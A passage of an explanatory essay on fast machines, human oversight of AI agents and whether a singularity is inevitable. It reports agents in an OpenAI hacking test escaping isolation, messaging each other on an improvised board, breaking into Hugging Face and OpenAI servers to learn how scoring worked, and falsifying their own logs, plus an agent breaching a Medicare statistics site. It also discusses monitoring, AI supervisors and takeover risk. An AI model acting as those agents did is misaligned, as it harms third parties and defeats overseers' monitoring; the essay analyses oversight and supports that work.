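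Commanders also have reasons to reject faster weapons. They do not want to shoot down their own aircraft, and a government that uses force to pressure an enemy needs to be able to stop when the enemy gives in. But if only one side's drones fire without waiting for approval, the other side may lose the exchange and stop requiring approval too. The wholesalers described earlier faced the same choice.

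The worst case would be a military version of the 2010 crash, in which two countries' automatic systems respond to each other and turn a border incident into a battle before either government understands what is happening. The E-mini recovered because a single exchange could stop everyone's trading at once, and the exchanges could cancel bad trades that evening. Two enemy countries have no shared authority that can halt both their systems, and they can't undo a missile strike.

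### Rules on human control

Governments have made some commitments about human control, mostly in general terms. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but not that a person approve every shot. New autonomous weapons normally need a special review by senior officials, but the directive exempts supervised systems that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. People have the least time to correct a mistake in these cases, but waiting for them to act would also be most dangerous.

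China has called for a ban on autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable. In 2022 it described these weapons as having several traits, including that nobody can stop them once they are running. A weapon with an off switch would fall outside that description, even if it acted too fast for anyone to use the switch. Countries have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, but none is in force.

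The commitments on nuclear weapons are clearer. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022. These statements are not binding, and they cover the final decision but not the warnings that would inform it. A leader with ten minutes to respond to a computer's report of an attack is formally in control, but is in much the same position as the Patriot crew.

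### From narrow systems to general AI

The market and weapons cases described here support part of the speed argument. People can lose control of a machine for minutes, with serious results, even if the machine is simple and never improves. In these cases, people regained control fastest where somebody had chosen a stopping rule in advance.

It is less clear whether stopping rules would work on a more general AI system. They work on exchanges because every order passes through the exchange's computers and a falling price is easy to measure. When an AI agent works across many websites, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, there is no central system through which all its actions pass and no single measure for detecting that it has gone wrong. Trading programs also do nothing to avoid a halt, whereas a system that plans how to reach a goal could treat a halt as an obstacle.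 The cases of Knight's program and the Patriot provide no evidence about how such a system would respond.

General AI might also do better than these machines, none of which could check, as Petrov did, whether what they had detected made sense. A language model can at least write out that kind of reasoning. If that took 25 seconds, as with the insurance claims earlier, it would finish in time for the Patriot crew's decision but much too late for the ship's gun. The check would be less useful if the same model also ran the warning system, because it might make the same mistake in both roles. Petrov's radar was useful because it did not depend on the satellites.

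Speed matters far more in markets and air defence than in most work, so the machines used there are poor evidence that hospitals or courts will have to work at the same pace.

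## People supervising fast AI agents

AI agents are language models that carry out a task by taking one action after another on a computer. So far they have been much slower than trading programs. Knight's program made about 1,500 trades per second, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 averaged about one action every 22 seconds. People can read and react at that pace, yet nobody at OpenAI stopped the break-in while it was happening.

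The records of two incidents from 2026 are detailed enough to show roughly how long people took to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment it meant to seal off from the internet and without some of the safeguards in its commercial products. Two METR employees and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, seemingly mainly to find out how the test was scored.

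Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, according to a company summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents got into the company's own systems on 11 July. Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that they gained administrator access to several groups of its servers in under 13 hours.

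OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier. The dates come from its technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What people at OpenAI did | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Noticing |
| 27 June | After an alert, staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Understanding, deciding |
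| 5 July | After an outage, staff took the affected system offline | Acting |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | Deciding |
| 19 July | A new alert led staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests | Noticing, acting |
| 20 July | Staff connected the activity with the break-in at Hugging Face | Understanding |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all use of the model mainly responsible | Acting |

On 27 June, the responders noticed the activity and understood much of it, including that the agents had improvised a message board. But they let the test continue, and OpenAI says that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the board's significance. Two weeks before the break-in, some staff already had enough information for the company to prevent it.

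Eight days passed between the agents' entry into Hugging Face's systems and the alert of 19 July. By then Hugging Face had published a notice about the attack, and on 17 July OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether any OpenAI data was affected. After the new alert, OpenAI's staff needed only about a day to work out that their own agents were the attackers.

iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained. Many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face removed what remained of the intrusion. The late alert still did harm, because between 13 and 19 July agents went on to attack OpenAI's own research systems and gained full control of one group of servers.

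Hugging Face noticed sooner. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so detection took between two and five days. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed it down.

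### Three months to report a breach

The second incident was smaller and took much longer to come to light. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses e-mails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

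| Step | Date completed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team recorded the breach | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia, the agency responsible | 10 September | 29 days |
| The agency read the e-mail | 11 September | 35 hours |
| The agency confirmed the weakness in its website | 15 September | 4 days |
| The prime minister's office learned of it | 19 September | 4 days |

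The breach took about an hour. OpenAI found it only by searching through records of billions of agent runs. It then waited four weeks before e-mailing an address meant for tips from the public, which the agency's staff checked once a day. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better.

### Reflexes, volume and institutions

Slow human reflexes don't explain any of these delays. The agents took 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, so an on-call team that needed an hour to react could have responded a dozen times in that period.

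The volume of activity explains more. Nobody can read billions of runs, so a breach that triggers no alert may stay hidden until someone searches for it. Volume also slowed the investigation of the July attack. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of AI time to analyse about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. But volume cannot explain the decision of 27 June, because an alert had already flagged the right activity.

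Most of the remaining delay came from how the organisations worked. OpenAI had software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favourable, since OpenAI used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitoring. In the Australian case, four weeks passed between a written record and an e-mail, though one person could have sent the e-mail in an afternoon.

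The fifth premise of the speed argument therefore held in both cases, but for reasons the organisations could change. OpenAI has since told responders to pause an activity after the most severe kind of alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the test. At the average pace of the July attack, agents would take about 80 actions in those 30 minutes. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdowns for severe problems fully automatic, much like a trading halt.

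Faster agents would give organisations less time to respond. If agents ten times as fast had attacked Hugging Face in the same way, the 13 hours would have shrunk to 78 minutes, and the on-call team would have had time for only one response.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

People can supervise an agent in three ways, which differ in how long the agent has to wait and how much it can do before anyone steps in.

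| Arrangement | Delay for the agent | What it can do before a person responds |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | A wait before every action | Nothing, if the person understands each request |
| A person watches and can stop it | None | Everything up to the moment the person notices and stops it |
| A person reviews the work afterwards | None | The whole task |

If a person needs ten seconds to approve each action, approving all 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered would take 49 hours, or about six eight-hour working days. Waiting for each approval would make an agent that acts every 22 seconds take about 45 percent longer to finish its task, provided that someone was available to approve actions day and night.

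Watching an agent as it works avoids delaying it, but requires steady attention, which people are bad at. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer for rare double jumps, and within half an hour they began to miss more of them. Reviewing the work afterwards lets people choose when to do it and check only a sample, but it works only for mistakes that can be undone. A programmer can discard bad code the next morning, for example, but can't undo the leak of a confidential file.

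Programmers who use AI agents seem to move from approving each action to watching the agent work as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have known better when to step in, though they may also have been doing different kinds of work.

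Supervisors can combine the three arrangements. An agent might read files freely but need approval before it deletes one or sends anything to another company. This avoids most of the waiting, as long as whoever writes the rules can tell in advance which actions are dangerous.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

A person who has time to check a machine may still not do it properly. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor the instruments of a simulated aircraft, some with a computer that pointed out important events. When the computer failed to mention an event, students using it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without the computer. When it gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 percent of the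 time, although their instruments showed that it was wrong.

Expertise makes people less likely to follow an AI's wrong suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. Nobody was rushing them, so a slower AI would not have solved the problem.

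Approval fatigue is the habit of agreeing to requests without reading them, because they are numerous and nearly all harmless. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of its permission requests. The figure alone does not show that users are careless, since most requests probably deserve approval. But reading each of 200 daily requests for ten seconds would take a programmer over half an hour and hardly ever turn up a problem, so few people are likely to keep doing it.

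These findings count against requiring a person to approve an agent's requests, even though that arrangement looks safest on paper. If the person approves a request in one second without reading it, the approval slows the agent down and prevents nothing, and the record makes that person look responsible for the result.

### When people and AI decide together

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested whether people add anything to an AI system's decisions. They pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. They expressed the 370 resulting comparisons as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary.

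People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both, with a gain of 0.46, when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Two of the pooled experiments show the pattern. People identified birds in photographs correctly 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent, but together they reached only 69 percent because people overruled the AI too often when it was right.

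As AI systems improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, and having a person decide every case will make the work slower and less accurate. This is a reason to take people out of routine decisions, but much less reason to take away their power to stop a machine. Most of these experiments measured average accuracy on ordinary cases, whereas a supervisor of agents is there for the rare case that does great damage. A supervisor who wrongly halts ten harmless tests and rightly halts one like OpenAI's would score poorly on accuracy but still be well worth paying.

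The experiments also predate today's agents. Participants mostly judged one answer at a time, which is much easier than following hundreds of agents that write to one another.

### Rules on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Companies must also make overseers aware of automation bias. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

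The duty sets no general limit on how long people may take to notice a problem. It also would probably not have covered the July attack, because the Act mostly exempts systems that a company is still developing and testing.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models requires them to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The company had not yet used the draft in training. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or turn against them. He also argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026).

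Being able to stop an agent shortens only the last stage of the response. OpenAI's staff already had that ability in June, and they used it on 19 July, within hours of seeing a reason to.

Microsoft's rule about failing a task addresses the cause more directly. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board during the attack. OpenAI is now training its models to report a task as broken, ask for help or stop. It also found that the models' tendency to attack computer systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A supervisor doesn't need to react quickly if the agent gives up at the right moment, but OpenAI still has to find out whether the training works in situations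 it did not foresee.

### Using AI to supervise AI

If there is too much activity for people to read, other AI systems can read it for them. Hugging Face first detected the July attack with a language model that sorts security alerts, and then used AI agents to reconstruct what the attackers had done. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face's investigation might have gone even faster if the safety filters on the leading commercial models it tried first had not blocked the work. The filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and now advises others to have such a model ready before they need it.

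The objection to AI supervisors is that people still have to trust a machine. Wijk and colleagues had this problem in their investigation, because they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. In one case an AI analyst described an agent's plainly deceptive behaviour without making clear that it was deceptive, and a second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have been too harsh. The investigators found no sign that either was lying, but a person relying on their summaries would have been misled.

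The records may be unreliable too. Agents in the attack tried to falsify the logs of their own actions because they wrongly expected the test's scoring system to read them. About 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsified passages. An AI supervisor could read such a log faster than any person but would still reach the wrong conclusion.

Moving trust from the agent to a supervisor can still be an improvement, because the supervisor has a narrower job and its owner can test it on thousands of past incidents, including staged ones, before relying on it. Several supervisors can also check one another if they tend to make different mistakes. If each misses one dangerous action in ten, two that err independently would both miss only one in a hundred, but two copies of the same model might both miss the same one in ten. This is a reason to choose a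 supervisor from a different developer than the agent's.

Someone also has to decide what happens when an automated supervisor raises the alarm. If it can halt the agent by itself, the response takes seconds, but false alarms will interrupt useful work. Calling a person instead delays the response until that person has read the evidence and decided what to do. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a compromise because it gives the responder time to dismiss a false alarm and settles in advance what to do if they are still unsure after half an hour.

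## Whether the singularity is inevitable

The sixth premise of the speed argument is that nobody will be able or willing to prevent the singularity. People often confuse three claims about the singularity. It is possible if no law of nature rules it out, likely if it will probably happen given what people will probably do, and inevitable only if it will happen whatever people do.

An event can be very likely and still avoidable. A smoker who has failed to give up ten times will probably smoke tomorrow, but nothing forces her to. Forecasters can show that an event is likely by studying trends and motives. Anyone who calls it inevitable also has to show that it can't be avoided.

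*AGI Safety Literature Review* calls it only "a distinct possibility" that AI will reach human level within a few decades and quickly pass it. In 2009, Nick Bostrom judged that technology would probably transform humanity but that nobody could guarantee it. Ray Kurzweil considered the singularity inevitable and called it our "destiny".

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil argues from history that technological progress is exponential, although he accepts that a single technology usually follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. He holds that as each technology levels off, a new one takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes, and that each S-curve is steeper than the last, so that together they form an exponential. He calls this pattern the law of accelerating returns.

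*Making AI Inevitable*, by the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), describes how Ray Kurzweil extends his law of accelerating returns from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, through life, brains and human tools, to a singularity in the mid-2040s. If such a law held, a decision by one government would hardly matter.

The forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, replied that the whole exponential may be the middle of one larger S-curve. The two are hard to tell apart early on. If a quantity A follows an S-curve with a ceiling K, it grows at the rate

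r × (1 − A/K)

where r is the rate it would have without a ceiling. At 1 percent of the ceiling it still grows 99 percent as fast as an exponential, and no historical record is accurate enough to reveal the difference. Kurzweil answered that he and Modis disagree only about how long the curves take to level off. But then the law alone cannot show that technology will reach a singularity before it levels off.

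S-curves can mislead too. In 2005 Modis fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of the population, but about 92 percent of Americans now use the internet.

Hutter warned that Kurzweil's graphs depend on which events he selects. He also described the economist Robin Hanson's version of the argument, which needs fewer data points. The world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming and every 900 years after farming began, and it has doubled every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. After another such jump, it might double every month or even every week, but two jumps are very little evidence of a pattern.

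A more basic problem is that these trends depend on people's decisions, such as chip companies choosing to keep hiring more researchers. The trends are good evidence of what people have wanted so far, but not of what would happen if they stopped paying for the work.

### Vinge on competition

Vinge argued that progress towards the singularity would continue even if every government were in "deadly fear" of it, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage. A law against such advances, he wrote, "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Chalmers heard the same reasoning when he spoke at West Point, the US military academy, where cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not try to prevent advanced AI, since a foreign power might then build it first.

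Whether this reasoning holds depends on what each side expects to gain. Suppose two countries each choose to race or to hold back, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from 0 (worst) to 3 (best).

| Outcome for one country | If it sees superintelligence as a prize | If it sees superintelligence as a danger to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 3 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 3 | 2 |
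| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

A country that sees the singularity as a prize does better by racing whatever its rival does, as Vinge supposed. If it sees a danger instead, it does better by doing the same as its rival. Suppose such a country scores 3 if both hold back, 2 if only it races, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability q, it can expect 3q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so holding back is better whenever q is above one half. Two countries that both see a danger therefore race only if they distrust each other, and anything that lets each one check on the other makes a race less likely.

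Vinge thought that superhuman machines might wipe out humanity, which would make them more of a danger than a prize. But governments may disagree about the danger, and a single government that sees only a prize is enough to start a race to build them.

His claim was also conditional. He wrote that the singularity will happen if it can, but allowed that it might not be possible. In that case, he expected computer hardware to stop improving early this century because nobody could automate its design.

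### A point of no return

Hutter suggested in 2012 that a singularity might already be unavoidable. He compared society to a spaceship just outside the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. The ship could in principle get away, but its engines are too weak. He cited the slow talks on climate change as evidence that resisting technology or market forces is "very difficult (but not impossible)".

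AI executives have since used the same image. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes Elon Musk as saying in February 2025 that we were on the event horizon, and Sam Altman as writing that June that we were past it. Altman almost certainly did not mean this literally, since he proposed limits on superintelligence in November 2026.

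Klainerman doubts that AI has reached any such point. Some programs already improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, and AlphaEvolve has produced better algorithms for training the language model it runs on. But no system keeps improving its general abilities without human help. He compares this to biology, where chemists have made many of life's components but never a living cell from simple chemicals.

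He also expects people to keep supplying the major new ideas in AI. That prediction looks less safe now that METR has estimated that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. But he is right that the loop still needs people, at least to pay for the chips and build the data centres. People can interrupt the loop as long as it depends on them.

### Chalmers's conditional conclusion

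Chalmers gave the most careful argument for expecting superintelligence, and he defended each of its three steps separately. He did not conclude that superintelligence is inevitable.

| Step | Main reason for it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI as intelligent as an average person | Evolution produced such intelligence without any foresight, so engineers should be able to | The brain may rely on something that no machine can reproduce |
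| AI more intelligent than any person | People can usually improve the method by which they built a program | The method may not be one that people can extend |
| AI far more intelligent than any person | Each system can design a better successor | Each improvement may be smaller than the last |

Chalmers also defended the first step by arguing that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour.

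The second step requires what he called an extendible method. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at conceiving does not produce cleverer babies. Simulating a brain more accurately would not make it cleverer either. Most software is different, because programmers can nearly always improve a program that already works.

The third step relies on his proportionality thesis that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation were 10 percent more intelligent than its designers, the 49th would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who designed the first. The thesis would fail if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the machines' ability to find them.

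Chalmers divided the defeaters that could block any of these steps into two kinds. Situational defeaters are circumstances such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Motivational defeaters are disinclination, where people or machines do not want to build anything more intelligent, and active prevention, where somebody stops them. He avoided defining a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, because that would have made his conclusion true by definition.

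Chalmers's conclusion is conditional on the absence of defeaters, or obstacles that would stop progress toward superintelligence. If each of the three steps has an independent 10 percent chance of meeting a defeater, and the rest of his argument is certain, the chance of superintelligence is 0.9³, or about 73 percent, which makes it likely but not inevitable. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind. Hutter agreed that disinclination was the most likely obstacle, though he did not think it very likely.

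Supporters of the singularity can reply that a single superhuman AI with the goal of building better ones would be enough. Chalmers accepted that this might make a singularity inevitable if such a system came first. If other superhuman systems already existed, they might be able to control it.

Chalmers also doubted that active prevention could work forever. A ban with a 1 percent risk of collapsing each year has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. If the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, that chance rises to 90 percent. Over a long enough period, a ban with a constant risk of collapse is almost certain to fail, so a claim of inevitability means little without a date. A ban that lasted a century would prevent a singularity within the lifetimes of nearly everyone alive today.

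### How belief in inevitability feeds the race

Fisher and Severini argue that people who call advanced AI inevitable are relying on a view of history more than on technical facts. In their account, the dispute turns on three questions that science cannot settle:

- whether anything non-biological can be intelligent, and how anyone would recognise it
- how long a stretch of history forecasters should extrapolate from
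- whether new ideas will keep outpacing the obstacles to progress

People who think AI will probably transform society need plausible answers to these questions, while those who think it is bound to do so need to be certain of the answers.

They find the same view of history even in writers who try to avoid it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's extrapolations and relied on surveys of experts instead. But only 31 percent of the people invited responded, and about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the surveyors had organised. Many of them may have answered because they already took the idea seriously.

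Believing that the singularity is inevitable can also help bring it about. A government that is sure somebody will build superintelligence has a strong reason to build it first. In the game of two frightened countries, that belief lowers q. A country that puts q at 40 percent will race, and its rival then has good reason to race too. Fisher and Severini conclude that if advanced AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

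Their argument explains how the belief could cause a race, but it does not show that the belief is false. Part of their case has also weakened since January 2025. They cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that an AI that learns from people will not outperform them, but AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Even so, testing a model cannot show whether governments will let companies build the next one.

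### Forecasts and their record

People have extrapolated from history to predict when the singularity will occur, and several of their dates have passed without it. This suggests that past trends do not fix its date.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Main basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams, 1909 | Progress goes to infinity by 2025 | Growth in coal output | Wrong |
| Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | World population goes to infinity on 13 November 2026 | Two thousand years of population figures | Wrong |
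| I. J. Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | His own judgement | Wrong |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity by 2021 | Growth in computing speed | Wrong |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Growth in computing hardware | Still open |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2030 | Estimates of when computers could simulate a brain | Still open |

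Adams, an American historian, noticed that coal output kept doubling and extended the pattern to human thought. Yudkowsky later marked his own essay obsolete and stopped defending the date it predicted.

Von Foerster's forecast is the most instructive. As Li and colleagues explain, he and two co-authors fitted a hyperbola to the world's population, with

N proportional to 1/(t* − t)

where t is the present date and t* is 13 November 2026. On this curve, the population doubles every time the remaining time halves. There were about 3 billion people in 1960, with some 66 years to go, so the curve gives 6 billion for 1993. The real figure was about 5.6 billion. By 2010 the curve gives 12 billion, but there were only 7 billion people.

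The formula worked fairly well for three decades after its publication and then failed badly, mainly because people in most of the world chose to have fewer children. In Chalmers's terms, this choice was a motivational defeater for the population singularity.

Failed predictions of its date discredit the method of extrapolation, but they do not prove that a singularity will never come. Knowing that it will come may also tell us little about when, as a model by Li and colleagues shows. In their model, growth is sure to reach infinity if one exponent is above zero. But if nobody knows the exponent and it may be very close to zero, the chance that growth has still not reached infinity after a long time t falls only in proportion to 1/t. The average wait is then infinite, even though the event is certain.

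Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress recently. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people with outstanding forecasting records, as well as AI experts, how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The forecasters gave it a 2.3 percent chance on average, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. These underestimates are a reason to be cautious about dismissing a forecast today because Good was wrong about 2000.

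Current estimates differ widely. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. In November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards high scores rather than helpfulness, and that models are learning to exploit flaws in the grading.

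The two estimates conflict less than they seem. An AI system could seize power without outperforming the best accountants and translators, and a risk can be high while remaining well below 50 percent. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, before the Hugging Face break-in and the autumn's mathematical results. Neither estimate supports the claim that the singularity is inevitable, since Christiano describes a risk and the institute's dates assume that the milestone arrives this century.

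### Technologies that people restrained

History also offers evidence about whether people can hold back a technology that they know how to build.

| Technology | What people did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combining genes from different species | Biologists paused some experiments in 1974 and agreed on safety rules in 1975 | Research resumed under the rules |
| Biological weapons | Countries signed a ban in 1972 | The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme |
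| Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Countries agreed in 1987 to phase them out | Use fell by about 99 percent |
| Nuclear weapons | Most countries promised, under a treaty of 1968, not to acquire them | Nine countries have them |
| Babies with edited genes | Many countries banned the practice | A Chinese scientist produced some in 2018 and went to prison |
| Fossil fuels | Countries have negotiated limits since the 1990s | Emissions are higher than when the talks began |

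The history of nuclear weapons does not support Vinge's claim that a law forbidding a technology merely lets someone else get it first. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but half a century after that date only nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not, however, get the countries that already had the weapons to give them up.

Restraint worked best where people gave up little. Manufacturers found substitutes for most of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and few people profit from gene-editing babies. Fossil fuels power most of the world economy, so countries have been much slower to give them up. The ban on biological weapons failed in the Soviet Union partly because the treaty did not provide for inspections.

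Like fossil fuels, AI is useful to almost everyone. A ban would also be hard to define, since a model that can repair software can often attack it too. A thief can also copy a finished model, which isn't possible with a uranium plant. But training a leading model takes a vast number of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and as much electricity as a city uses. That makes the largest projects easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory. They may become harder to find, because better software lets developers achieve the same result with fewer chips.

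### Proposals to slow AI

By late 2026 the leading AI companies were themselves proposing restraint. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports Jakub Pachocki's suggestion that companies limit their models partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens

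loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Under Pachocki's plan, each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and wanted companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit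 should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to companies that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the company described the competitive disadvantage of pausing as real. But the pause was voluntary, so OpenAI can also choose to resume.

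Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems and writing code. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in their ability to hack.

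Kaplan also warned that the measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning and that they could easily game it. For example, a company close to its limit could test its model on unusually hard-to-predict text to make the model look weaker than it is.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes other measures, covering how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators working inside the company much the same access as its own risk assessors.

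In Li and colleagues' equations, spending a fixed share of research effort on oversight does not change whether oversight or capability eventually pulls ahead, except in a borderline case, but diverting more effort away from capability research as capability grows does change how strong the feedback must be before growth explodes. This favours rules that tighten as models improve, rather than a fixed safety budget.

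Governments have made proposals too. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at twice the old pace, it will make as much progress in those 18 months as it used to make in three years.

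On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. His office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Countries can agree on a shared principle more easily than on a limit, but the principle will not restrain anyone until countries decide what counts as control.

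### Rivals, verification and the cost of delay

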